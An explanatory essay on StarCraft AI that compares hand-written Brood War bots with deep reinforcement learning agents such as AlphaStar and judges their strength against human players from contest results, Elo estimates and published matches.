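Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, compared EISBot, which averaged 207 orders a minute, with Overmind, which averaged 3,397 and had peaks of over 10,000 in battle. EISBot still beat Overmind frequently, using a mostly fixed strategy that Weber hadn't designed for that purpose. He suggested that many of Overmind's orders had no effect on the game, and that giving too many reduced the damage its units did. Overmind was also weak against early attacks, so EISBot's opening may explain some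 of the wins, and Weber doesn't say how many games the bots played. He concluded that bots didn't need a speed limit to make games against people fair, though DeepMind later set one for AlphaStar.

Even well-used speed can't easily make up for a badly organised attack. Lanchester's equations, which Jay Scott describes as a very simplified way to estimate the outcome of a battle, show why. In their usual form for ranged combat, an army's strength is

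strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

The number of soldiers is squared because a larger army does more damage and also takes longer to destroy. Suppose a bot and a person have 20 soldiers each, and the bot's control makes its soldiers twice as effective. If they all fight at once, the bot's strength is 2 × 20² = 800 against the person's 400, and the bot wins with about 14 soldiers left. If the bot sends its soldiers in four groups of five, one after another, each group's strength is only 2 × 5² = 50. The four groups reduce the person's strength from 400 to 200, so the person wins with about 14 soldiers left.

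In the equations, every soldier can always fire, so they fit dragoons better than zealots, which have to reach their target first. But the equations still show how Skynet could control its units well and waste a winning position against Vinyals by sending in zealots one at a time.

### What it takes to adapt

Ontañón and colleagues examined whether bots chose their openings to suit the opponent. They sorted the openings in recorded games from the 2011 and 2012 AIIDE contests into types found in professional play, such as dark templar as early as possible. No opening is best against everything, so a bot that adapted should have opened differently against different rivals.

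The top three bots in both years, Skynet, AIUR and UAlbertaBot, hardly adapted their strategies to their opponents. The one exception was Skynet, which built dragoons from three gateways against Terran opponents instead of its usual zealots from two.

These types are broad, so the analysis may have missed some variation. AIUR, for example, chose among several moods, some of which may have counted as the same opening. BroodwarBotQ, which came fourth in 2012, also did more than choose whichever of its own strategies had won most. Churchill reports that it learned which strategies each opponent used and changed its own as its predictions became more reliable. But it learned between games, and adapting during a game is harder.

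A player first has to infer the opponent's mostly hidden plan. Scott describes a 2009 game in which the Korean professional Horang2 hid a worker in the base of his opponent, Light, before Light had begun looking for one. Light checked the north of his base twice. Just after the second check, the hidden worker moved there and put up Protoss buildings, and Horang2 easily won. He had probably studied Light's earlier games and knew when the checks would come. Scott expects that one defeat would have been enough for Light to work out where the worker had been and look there next time. A bot that recorded only wins and losses would not learn why its script had failed.

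Bots had trouble with much simpler inferences. In recorded games from the 2015 Student StarCraft AI Tournament, another yearly bot contest, Scott saw Protoss units repeatedly walk into siege tank fire, retreat, and walk back into range once the tanks were out of sight.

The player then has to find a counter-plan, whose benefit may appear only several steps later. In one of Scott's examples, a Protoss player builds corsairs, fighters that attack only other aircraft. The Zerg player has to answer with hydralisks, which the Protoss player can then threaten with psionic storms. A rule that matches one enemy unit with one response covers only one step of this sequence. Some bots could carry soldiers into an enemy base by air, but Ontañón and colleagues found none that could work out for itself when to do so.

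Programmers could have written more rules, such as attacking whenever the opponent expands. Churchill considered this but doubted that it would advance AI research. Some academic bots may have been weaker than necessary because their developers were more interested in general methods than in long lists of rules.

Finally, a player has to judge each fight by its effect on the rest of the game, as Djem5 did when he ran past tscmoo's defences. A combat simulator can estimate who will win a fight, but it can't judge that wider effect.

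### Where search worked

Looking ahead was the obvious way to replace hand-written judgement, and it worked very well for build orders. Churchill and Buro took 520 build orders from 100 recorded games by professionals and other strong tournament players, including Song, and gave their planner the same goals in two-minute steps. For plans lasting up to about four minutes, the planner's build orders were at least as fast as the human ones in 90% of cases. For longer plans, up to about seven minutes, they were no more than 9% slower in 90% of cases. The comparison favoured the program, because the players may have changed goals partway through, while the planner always had a fixed goal.

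Build orders suit search because players rarely interfere with each other early in the game. The planner could therefore leave out the enemy, and it treated mining as a steady income instead of tracking each worker. But the planner didn't choose which army to aim for, so a bot could build one as quickly as Song and still end up with the wrong units.

In a battle, the planner also has to consider the enemy's moves. With ten possible actions per unit, eight units can be given orders in 10⁸ combinations, and 50 units in 10⁵⁰. Considering every reply by an equal enemy army squares these numbers, to 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁰⁰. The pruning that chess programs use can at best halve the exponent, which still leaves 10⁵⁰ possibilities for the larger battle. In 40 milliseconds, a search could try only tens of thousands of moves.

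Even a battle with eight units a side has too many possible sequences of moves to check them all. The program in *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios* (Churchill, Saffidine and Buro, 2012) first tried moves suggested by simple scripts, because finding a good move early let it rule out more of the others. It searched only a short way ahead, then estimated who would win by having scripts play out the rest of the battle for both sides. Its combat model also left out the fog of war, spells and collisions between units.

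For larger battles, Churchill and Buro's *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft* had the program choose a script for each unit instead of an individual action. Four scripts and 50 units still give about 10³⁰ combinations, so the program tried each script for one unit at a time, simulated the battle and kept the best choice. One pass through the whole army took only 200 simulations. In simulated battles of up to 50 units a side, this method beat the earlier search methods while choosing scripts within 40 milliseconds, but units could only do what was already in the scripts.

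In *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*, Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve (2017) tried the method in StarCraft itself and found that it beat other techniques only where its simulator closely matched the game.

The full game is much harder than a battle because a decision may not matter until several minutes later. Five minutes is 7,200 frames, and much of what happens in that time is hidden. Scott proposed searching over groups of units and regions of the map instead of individual units, and a bot called MaasCraft already planned its army's movements in roughly this way. This makes the search much smaller, but the programmer has to decide which details to leave out. Sometimes a small detail decides the game, as when a zealot got through a gap in krasi0's wall.

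### Why people could beat the same bot again and again

A scripted bot tends to respond the same way whenever a situation recurs, so a person can exploit the same mistake repeatedly. Bakuryu's trick of distracting Skynet with zerglings also worked on AIUR in a demonstration game, so the weakness wasn't limited to one programmer's bot. Scott points to a match at the 2015 student tournament in which an average player lost the first game badly to a bot and then won the second.

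Bots took much longer than people to learn about their opponents. In 2013, AIUR tried each of its five moods twice on each of three map sizes, so it played 30 games against an opponent before using what it had learned.

Churchill thought that bots would improve most against people if they could detect when an opponent was exploiting them. This is difficult because each action may look sensible on its own. At the 2012 CIG contest, for example, UAlbertaBot's workers reasonably chased a scout from a bot called Nova, but they sometimes followed it across the map into Nova's base, where they were killed.

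### Beating bots and beating people

Bot A could beat bot B, and B could beat C, even if A could not beat C. Churchill noted such a circle among Skynet, UAlbertaBot and AIUR in 2011, but it could be luck. AIUR won 19 of its 30 games against Skynet, and if the two bots were equal, it would have won at least that many about 10% of the time.

The 2013 contest gave stronger evidence because each pair of bots played 200 games. Skynet beat AIUR 169–31, and AIUR beat IceBot 152–48. From these results, the Elo formula, which places all bots on a single scale of strength, predicts that Skynet would win about 95% of its games against IceBot. Skynet actually lost 105–95, which is close enough to call the two bots equal.

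Changing a bot to beat one rival could also make it worse against others. Xelnaga was a version of AIUR changed to attack early with dark templar. At CIG 2012 it beat Skynet, the overall winner, in about 70% of their games on three-player maps, often by killing Skynet's workers. But it consistently lost to AIUR and finished sixth.

The contests ranked bots by the share of games they won, so beating the weakest entrant counted as much as beating the strongest. This rewarded any strategy that most bots couldn't counter, even if a human would have looked for a counter after the first defeat. KillerBot did well on an online bot ladder in late 2012, and its second version held first place for more than a month. Ximp then appeared and beat the rest with its carriers. According to Ontañón and colleagues, neither bot could adapt, but no other bot could counter their strategies.

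Programmers changed their bots between contests, but mainly in response to each other. After UAlbertaBot won in 2013, several rivals added strategies designed to beat it, and the same version finished seventh at AIIDE the next year. Results also depended on which bots entered. Churchill attributed UAlbertaBot's 2013 win partly to the absence of AdjutantBot, which had beaten it at CIG, and the presence of Ximp, which it beat 196–4.

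A bot's programmer could sometimes win more games against other bots by fixing crashes than by improving strategy. According to the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition report for 2015, crashes and time limits decided about 8% of that year's games, and one entrant, Cimex, crashed in 23% of its games.

### The games that control did win

Fast control was still valuable. Churchill, Saffidine and Buro thought it had decided many battles between the top three bots. They also quote Jaedong, one of the best StarCraft players ever, saying he "won a lot of games on that micro alone". Control can decide a game when the two sides are otherwise about equal, and weaker players were closer to the bots in strategy than experts were. This may be why tscmoo and krasi0 could win some games on ICCup.

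The bots might have won more games with the same control and better strategy. In 2011, Churchill and Buro gave UAlbertaBot's planner goals based on expert knowledge, and the bot beat some amateurs. They don't report the scores or the players' ranks, so it isn't clear how much the expert goals helped. Some of the judgement the bots lacked was fairly simple. If Skynet had grouped its zealots, for example, it might well have won its first game against Vinyals. To beat Bakuryu or Song, it would have had to avoid many more mistakes, including some that its programmer hadn't foreseen.

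## How much stronger did hand-written bots become after 2015?

Hand-written bots became much stronger against other bots. The version of the Terran bot Iron that finished third at AIIDE 2017 won 82% of its games that year, but 52% when the organisers entered it again two years later. Progress against people is harder to measure because few games played after 2017 have a published score.

### From one plan to many

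Igor Dimitrijevic, a French software developer, won AIIDE in 2016 with Iron. As Čertický and colleagues describe it, Iron has no central commander. Each unit switches among 25 behaviours on its own, with the aim of reaching and destroying the enemy's main base. Other parts of the program, called experts, each manage one kind of unit, building or research and report how urgently it needs resources. Dimitrijevic wanted to keep the bot from getting stuck, hesitating or becoming predictable, according to *2017 Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017).

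Iron used the same build order in every game and then reacted to what the opponent built, but it didn't learn from earlier games. This is probably why it lost the 2017 contest. It led for most of the two weeks, but ZZZKBot and PurpleWave learned which of their strategies worked and overtook it around round 85 of 110.

PurpleWave, a Protoss bot by Dan Gant, had far more plans to choose from. Gant began writing it in January 2017, and that year it finished less than one percentage point behind ZZZKBot. He arranged its strategies as a graph, in which each opening can lead to several mid-game plans and then to different late-game armies. In battle, PurpleWave simulates a few tactics for each side, such as charging, running away or fighting with workers, and chooses the one that gives it the best result against the enemy's strongest reply. For example, if charging would gain three units against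 an enemy that runs but lose five against one that fights, and retreating would lose one unit either way, PurpleWave would retreat.

SAIDA, a Terran bot from a Samsung team, won AIIDE in 2018. MIT Technology Review reports that its programmers specified by hand which strategy it should use against each approach an opponent might take. They were also working on a version that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but it wasn't ready in time. According to a forum user who followed the bots, SAIDA predicted a rush, for example, if it saw three gateways and the upgrade that lets dragoons shoot farther. The leading bots of 2011 and 2012 had hardly adapted to their opponents.

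The 2019 winner, Locutus, was a modified version of Steamhammer. Bruce Nielsen, who wrote Locutus, says in *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results* (Churchill and Kelly, 2019) that "basically everything" it does is either a fixed opening or a rule-based reaction. For example, it builds mobile detectors once the enemy can make hidden units, which is nearly the same rule that EISBot had in 2010. Nielsen concentrated on the fundamentals, mainly a strong economy and large armies of basic units, and added some tricks to exploit common weaknesses in bots, such as secretly placing buildings near the enemy base. Locutus won 90% of its games, which suggests that careful work on familiar methods could still produce large gains.

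In 2017, the organisers had similarly seen no sudden leap across the field. They thought most of the improvement came from programmers who watched games, fixed obvious errors and added more knowledge of StarCraft. On the ladder of the Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT), programmers were also updating five or six bots a day in 2017, up from at most two a week in 2015.

Some programmers also designed their bots to play against humans. Martin Rooijackers told Rock Paper Shotgun that after the 2015 CIG contest he stopped trying to exploit faults in other bots and gave LetaBot a general style meant to beat both bots and humans. He found it hardest to make the bot survive early attacks while expanding quickly. Once it reached the mid-game, its ability to do many things at once helped it a great deal.

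Recognising an opponent's plan remained difficult. Steamhammer sorts enemy openings into types, such as a fast rush or an early expansion. At AIIDE 2022, it failed to identify the plan of Stardust, one of the strongest bots, in 142 of their last 200 games. Against the tournament winner, BananaBrain, it tried 65 openings over 200 games and won 12% of the games.

### How much of CherryPi was learned?

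The version of CherryPi that Song Byung-gu beat in 2017 was hand-engineered, so his win is not evidence about deep learning. CherryPi came from Facebook's AI research lab, and the BBC drew attention to the company's involvement at the time. Čertický and colleagues list rules, combat simulation and saved results among the bot's techniques, but no machine learning. It chose from a fixed list of strategies with UCB1, the formula that UAlbertaBot had used in 2012.

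The lab had designed CherryPi so that learned modules could later replace hand-written ones. By the end of 2018, the lab had made this change for at least two jobs. One model could switch the bot's strategy several times during a game, each time picking the one it rated most likely to win. Another, trained on recordings of human games, helped place buildings. These details come from a forum user who linked to the developers' blog, but MIT Technology Review also reports that the 2018 entry used machine learning.

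CherryPi rose from sixth place at AIIDE 2017 to second in 2018. The 2018 version combined hand-written and learned parts, so it doesn't count as a purely hand-written bot. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the learned parts, because the lab also had a year to improve the rest of the bot. SAIDA, which used no machine learning, finished ahead of CherryPi in 2018.

Other bots also combined hand-written code with machine learning. Cpac, which placed fourth in 2017, took most of its code from Steamhammer and UAlbertaBot, but a small neural network trained on recorded games chose which soldiers to build after the scripted opening ended. Steamhammer now has a machine-learning component too, which Scott calls the evaluator.

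### Old bots in new contests

A bot that stays the same can be used to measure how much the others have improved. In 2017 the AIIDE organisers automatically re-entered any bot that had won at least 30% of its games the year before and had no new version. Six bots returned this way, including the former winners Skynet and IceBot, and none made the top ten.

The table compares three bots at two contests each. The last column shows how much the Elo gap between each bot and its average opponent changed, as calculated from the bot's win rates.

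| Bot | Earlier contest | Later contest | Change in Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUR | 73%, AIIDE 2015 | 56%, CIG 2018 | −131 |
| Iron | 82%, AIIDE 2017 | 52%, AIIDE 2019 | −243 |
| DaQin | 69%, AIIDE 2019 | 40%, AIIDE 2021 | −215 |

The figures for Iron and DaQin probably exaggerate the field's progress. AIIDE shrank from 28 entrants in 2017 to 14 in 2019 and 10 in 2021, and a smaller contest has fewer weak bots to beat. Iron's rivals could also study its published code, while Iron couldn't learn from its losses. But DaQin's author may have updated it between the two contests, and if that made it stronger, the field improved more than DaQin's figure suggests.

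AIUR gives a fairer comparison in some ways, because both contests had more than 20 entrants and it could learn at both. *CIG 2018 what AIUR learned* calls its 56% win rate a strong result for a bot that could barely control units in battle and hadn't changed since 2014. AIUR's rating fell 131 points in three years, or about 44 a year, compared with about 120 a year for Iron. The average entrant therefore probably improved by between 40 and 120 Elo points a year, though this is a rough estimate because the three contests had different maps, rules and opponents.

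The best bots may have improved faster than the average. SAIDA won in 2018, but Samsung withdrew it before the 2019 contest. The organisers estimated that it would have placed third, behind Locutus and PurpleWave, but didn't explain how they reached this estimate.

Stardust then won 95.6% of its games in the 2021 contest, according to results published by Memorial University of Newfoundland. It beat the runner-up, BananaBrain, 126–24, which corresponds to a lead of about 288 Elo points. By 2023, that lead had almost vanished. *AIIDE 2023* (2023), a post on Scott's blog, shows that BananaBrain finished first with a win rate of 84.5% and won 48% of its games against Stardust. Stardust's author had also improved his bot in the meantime, so BananaBrain must have become considerably stronger.

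Even in 2023, bots could have surprising weaknesses. McRave and Steamhammer split their games about evenly, and Steamhammer won 97% of its games against UAlbertaBot. By the Elo formula, McRave should have beaten UAlbertaBot about as often, but it lost 65% of their games. UAlbertaBot still rushed with every race, so McRave was probably weak against early attacks, the same weakness that ZZZKBot had exploited in 2015.

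Bots also play each other all year on a ladder called BASIL. *Steamhammer* gives the bot's rating there as 2,929 in October 2026, but no humans play on the ladder, so the rating doesn't show how strong the bot is against people.

### Hand-written bots in StarCraft II

Hand-written bots eventually moved to StarCraft II. In 2017 UAlbertaBot became the basis for CommandCenter, the first bot that could play both Brood War and StarCraft II. Programmers then set up a ladder where StarCraft II bots play each other.

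Peters, Esfandiari and West, in *Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II*, compared 798 games from that ladder with 45,834 games between people. The bots averaged 3,465 actions per minute and the people 90. Faster players tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65 among people but only 0.15 among bots. Squared, these correlations mean that differences in speed accounted for about 42% of the variation in ratings among people and 2% among bots. Extra speed apparently makes little difference once every bot is faster than any person.

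As on BASIL, the ratings come only from games between bots. Peters and colleagues also don't separate hand-written bots from those that used machine learning, which would have been difficult because most bot authors kept their code private.

### Games against people since 2018

After SAIDA's victory in 2018, Churchill told MIT Technology Review that bots could beat some amateurs but were nowhere near as good as experts.

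The most detailed accounts of games from this period come from a forum thread, *AI is coming to StarCraft Brood War*. In December 2018, an enthusiast used it to invite D- and C-ranked players to face the newest bots, and later arranged games on ICCup. The reports vary a good deal in quality.

| Human player | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C to C+ | Lost a game to one of the top bots | The player's own account |
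| About C | Lost three games to a bot | Second-hand, from a friend |
| Former B− to A− players | Beat Locutus and BananaBrain easily, but BananaBrain won one game | A forum post that mentions recordings but gives no full score |
| Soulkey, a professional | Lost to a bot | Unconfirmed |

The C to C+ player was playing Zerg and preparing mutalisks. The bot began to expand, cancelled the new base, and built three hidden gateways instead. It attacked with 20 zealots just before the mutalisks were ready. His scout in the bot's base had seen nothing unusual, and he wrote that the bot had "outsmarted" him. The plan was good, but it depended on surprise, and he might have looked for hidden gateways in a second game.

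The stronger players beat the bots even when they used a race they didn't normally play. They often won with early attacks that the bots hadn't faced in games against other bots. Another player described an even simpler method, which was to put a building where a Terran bot planned to land its command centre, the main Terran building, at its second base. The bot couldn't adapt. Its programmer assumed that the player already knew about this weakness, but the player had never faced the bot before.

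These reports suggest that bots had improved, perhaps by about a rank, since the 2016 league, in which they usually lost to C players. The evidence is thin because the thread covers only a few games and players disagreed about what the ranks meant by then. One thought ICCup had lost so many players that someone ranked B+ five years earlier might now be only C. Another pointed out that D players had already been losing to bots more than a year before.

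A win over Soulkey would be more remarkable, since he was a leading Korean professional. The post refers to a video but doesn't include the bot's name, the score, or any indication of whether Soulkey was playing seriously. According to the same post, the bot might still lose to a D+ player. Even if the game took place as described, one win under unknown conditions wouldn't show that the bot was as good as a professional.

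More formal matches followed at the Artificial Intelligence StarCraft Tournament (AIST), which invited highly ranked Brood War players to face the winning bot of each season. Peters and colleagues studied 18 recordings from three seasons and found that the bots gave commands much faster than the humans, but they don't report who won. According to the website of the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition in 2024, the best human players still had the upper hand, but this claim appears in a general introduction and doesn't refer to any particular match.

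None of these games had a known limit on the bots' speed. One participant in the forum thread argued that this didn't matter much, because the challenge was to outsmart people rather than play like them. The experts' wins are more convincing because they came despite a large disadvantage in speed. A bot's win would be harder to interpret, since the bot might have won through control that no person could match.

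The best bots may have improved a lot since those 2018 games. In the Sejong study, bots from 2011 to 2015 were about 780 Elo points behind the experts, with a low estimate of 480. Bots seem to have gained 40 to 120 points a year against each other. If they gained as much against people, they would have improved by 120 to 360 points by 2018, which would still have left them well behind the experts. By 2023 they would have improved by 320 to 960 points, enough at the upper end to match an expert.

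That calculation probably overstates their progress, because programmers still prepared their bots mainly for other bots. A bot such as Stardust or BananaBrain might now win a single game against an expert who had never seen it. But no match with a known score shows a hand-written bot beating experts regularly, with or without a speed limit.

Scott's plans for Steamhammer in October 2026 also suggest that some basic skills were still missing. He wanted to teach it to run past an enemy's defences, as Djem5 had done to tscmoo in 2015, and to drop soldiers into a base by air. He had just improved its use of carriers "from absurd to poor", which was still good enough to beat most bots.

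## What did deep reinforcement learning change?

Deep reinforcement learning produced the first programs to beat professionals at StarCraft II, less than two years after early attempts at the full game had failed to produce a single win. In this method, a deep neural network takes in a description of the game and gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network so that actions become more likely if they led to better results than expected. Programmers don't write rules for what to build or when to attack.

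### A slow start

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard released tools for training programs on StarCraft II. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) used them to train three kinds of network on the full game, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The networks saw one part of the map at a time, as a person does, and gave about 180 commands a minute.

None of the networks learned to beat the easiest built-in AI. The most successful one lifted its Terran buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, until the game ended in a draw after 30 minutes. A network that never wins has no winning games to learn from, but it still earns more from a draw than from a defeat. Most of the networks rewarded for the in-game score instead of the result left their first workers mining and built nothing.

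The same networks did better on small exercises. In one, marines fought waves of Zerg ground units called roaches. The best network averaged 101 points, compared with 41 for a DeepMind game tester at novice level and 215 for a player from Grandmaster, the top league. But in an exercise that required building a base to produce marines, the best network averaged 6 points and the novice 138. Like the hand-written bots, the networks were better at combat than at tasks that took several steps to produce a benefit.

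Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018), at the Chinese company Tencent, got further in *TStarBots* by making the problem smaller. They wrote 165 high-level actions by hand. One built a spawning pool by picking a random worker and finding a valid site, so the network had to decide only when to build. Another 100 sent soldiers from one zone of the map to another, but the researchers allowed the network only three of those in their tests. That left 68 actions, and the network chose one about every two seconds.

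The resulting agent, TStarBot1, won 81% of its games against the hardest built-in AI, which cheats by seeing the whole map and collecting extra resources. But in an informal test against people, it won only 2 of 11 games. Its opponents were competitive amateurs from Diamond and Platinum, the third and fourth highest of StarCraft II's seven leagues, and they beat it consistently once they recognised its zergling rush.

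A second Tencent agent, TStarBot2, used hand-written rules throughout and won 2 of 9 games against the same range of players, so learning had made no clear difference to results against people. Liu, Pang and colleagues later extracted high-level actions from experts' games instead of writing them by hand (*On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*).

### Imitation first

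*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar. At each step, AlphaStar's network chose the type of order, the units to carry it out, the target, and how long to wait before the next observation. It had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and no ready-made high-level actions.

DeepMind first trained the network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ladder. The network learned to predict each player's next action. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. With each game, the network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so it learned to play many different openings depending on the summary it was given.

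Learning from human games was enough to produce a fairly good player. Before any reinforcement learning, the network played 30 games with each race on Battle.net and reached an average rating above 84% of ranked players. The 2017 networks, which learned without human games, hadn't beaten the easiest built-in AI.

### Learning from wins and losses

The next stage was reinforcement learning, again with a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. A second part of the network, the value function, predicts the result from the current position. Suppose it predicts 0.2 and AlphaStar goes on to win. The result is 0.8 better than predicted, so training makes the actions that followed more likely. If AlphaStar loses, the result is 1.2 worse than predicted, and training makes them less likely. (The real calculation also uses predictions from later in the game.)

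During training, AlphaStar's value function also received information about the opponent's side of the map. This made its predictions more accurate, so a good decision was less likely to be penalized because of bad luck with hidden information. Against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their test games, while those trained without the extra information won 22%. AlphaStar played people without the value function, so the extra training information didn't reveal anything hidden in those games.

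Reinforcement learning could easily have destroyed what the network had learned from people. An agent that is good with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, so it would stop building them before learning to use them. To prevent this, DeepMind penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from the imitation network's choices and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game.

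DeepMind tested the effect of each part in a smaller experiment with one race and one map. The table shows the results as the parts are added in order, ending with the two kinds of exploiter agent explained below.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Plus a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
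| Plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

The agent trained without human games was weaker than the "Very Easy" built-in AI, which scored 418 on this scale. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation gained only 84 points until training also favored continuing to play in human ways. Each Elo point in the paper represents a smaller difference in strength than a point in the Brood War bot ratings. A 400-point lead means winning about 73% to 84% of games, depending on the version of the paper's formula, compared with 91% on the usual scale.

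These results suggest that AlphaStar couldn't have become strong without human games, at least with this amount of training, although it is often taken as an example of a program that taught itself.

### A league of opponents

AlphaStar practised against other versions of itself. An agent that plays only its latest version may forget how to beat earlier ones and cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained only against its latest version was rated nearly as high as the best alternative, but its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that also included old opponents.

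DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of its agents in a "league" and matched each learning agent mainly against the ones it found hardest. If the agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, the opponent receives a weight of

weight = (1 − *x*)ᵖ

The number *p* controls how strongly the method favours difficult opponents. Here is an invented example with *p* = 2.

| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Weight | Share of games |
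|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| B | 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
| C | 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

AlphaStar's main agents played about half of their training games under a rule that matched them more often with opponents they tended to lose to. To do well under this rule, an agent had to fix its worst match-ups, whereas the yearly bot contests counted every win equally. Most of the main agents' other games were against current agents.

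An agent that plays only its own past versions may never have its weaknesses exposed, so the league also contained agents trained to exploit them. "Main exploiters" tried to beat the current main agents, of which there was one for each race. "League exploiters" looked for strategies that no other agent in the league could beat. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general. If it found a rush that worked, a copy of it joined the league, and the main agents had to learn a defence. Exploiters were often reset to the imitation network so that they would try new strategies.

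The exploiters raised the main agents' rating, but they did more to make the league as a whole harder to exploit. When DeepMind compared leagues, with each using its best mixture of agents, the score rose from 6% with main agents only to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

The full league also contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only around 200 made up entirely of main agents. Main agents were a minority of the league, which explains only a small part of the difference. They rarely formed the kind of cycle seen among Skynet, AIUR and IceBot.

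A hand-written bot improved only when its programmer noticed a weakness and fixed it, often after a rival had exploited it for a whole tournament. AlphaStar's league automated much of that work by training some agents to exploit weaknesses in others. Over 44 days, it trained 12 agents at once, using 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for each, and produced almost 900 versions. Weaknesses that the exploiting agents didn't find could still remain.

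### The matches with professionals

The December 2018 games used an earlier version of AlphaStar with a simpler league, and they took place under quite different conditions from the later ladder test.

| Date | Opponent | Conditions | AlphaStar's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional playing outside his main race | No camera, looser limits on speed | Won 5–0 |
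| December 2018 | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional playing his main race | Same | Won 5–0 |
| January 2019 | MaNa | Camera, prototype with seven days of training | Lost 1–0 |
| 2019 | Players on the European ladder | Camera, tighter limits, all three races | Grandmaster |

In December, AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. "No camera" means that it could see every unit not hidden by the fog of war at once, without having to move a screen around the map. DeepMind's announcement of the matches, *AlphaStar* (2019), described MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

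If the two sides were equally good, AlphaStar would win all ten games only about once in a thousand attempts, so these wins are much stronger evidence than any single game by a hand-written bot. But the professionals faced a different agent in each game, and the agents preferred different armies, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site. MaNa and TLO therefore could not learn one opponent's habits and exploit them in the next game, which is how people had usually beaten bots.

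The live game in January showed that AlphaStar could still have such habits. The camera version responded badly to MaNa's harassment, and he kept exploiting the mistake until he won. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) gives three possible reasons for the loss: the camera, too little training, or flaws that all the agents shared. Korzekwa thinks the first two mattered most. The new agent had only half as much training as those that beat MaNa in December, and it seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. One game is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

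### Grandmaster on the ladder

For the 2019 ladder test, AlphaStar had to view the game through a camera and could give at most 22 different orders in any five seconds. It played anonymously on four maps against people who had opted in to the experiment. The final version played 30 games with each race and reached Grandmaster level with all three, placing it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. Grandmaster includes only the top 200 players in a region, so most Grandmaster players count as experts on the scale used here, and some are professionals.

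AlphaStar's Match Making Rating (MMR), Blizzard's version of Elo, was 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. TLO's rating at the time was about 6,334. DeepMind's formula for these ratings predicts that the Protoss agent would win about 46% of its games against a player with TLO's rating, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. With only 30 games per race, each rating could be off by around 250 points in either direction.

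AlphaStar, playing its best race, was thus roughly as good as some professionals, but the ladder results don't show that it was better than the strongest human players. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) overstates its performance by calling it superhuman.

The ladder also didn't test how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ended an earlier round of testing after players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's. Games shared online suggest that some weaknesses remained. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar accounts trapping themselves behind their own buildings, crowding units into a dangerous passage, and sticking to a plan that wasn't working. MaNa also saw weaknesses in the final version.

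### Did AlphaStar win by being faster?

After the December matches, DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than speed. It averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind also reported that an agent with a camera had become almost as strong as the others on its internal rating scale.

These figures don't settle the question. TLO's average action rate was high partly because he held down keys that repeat a command very quickly. DeepMind added a note explaining this five days after the announcement, and acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The internal ratings came from games between agents, so, like the ratings of hand-written bots, they don't directly measure strength against humans. They placed the camera version well above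 MaNa, but a prototype of that version lost to him.

Korzekwa found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than MaNa and had a lower five-second peak, at 495 actions per minute against 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, where nearly every action moved a unit, chose a target or used a special ability.

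Korzekwa measured how fast professionals act in battle, using 15 games between them. Their five-second peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and none clearly went above about 450 once he discounted repeated commands and orders to produce units. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions and over 500 on six. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had probably made a substantial difference.

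His measurements are approximate. He decided by eye which moments counted as combat, he chose players that forum users considered fast, and his software sometimes got the timing of actions wrong by a few seconds. But these errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the gap matches what many viewers saw.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, though, because hand-written bots had been much faster than AlphaStar for years without beating professionals. Unlike those bots, AlphaStar could plan well enough to make use of its speed. In DeepMind's experiments, both raising and lowering AlphaStar's speed limit made it weaker. Raising it may have hurt because AlphaStar then spent more of its training on combat and less on learning different strategies.

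### What would make a match fair?

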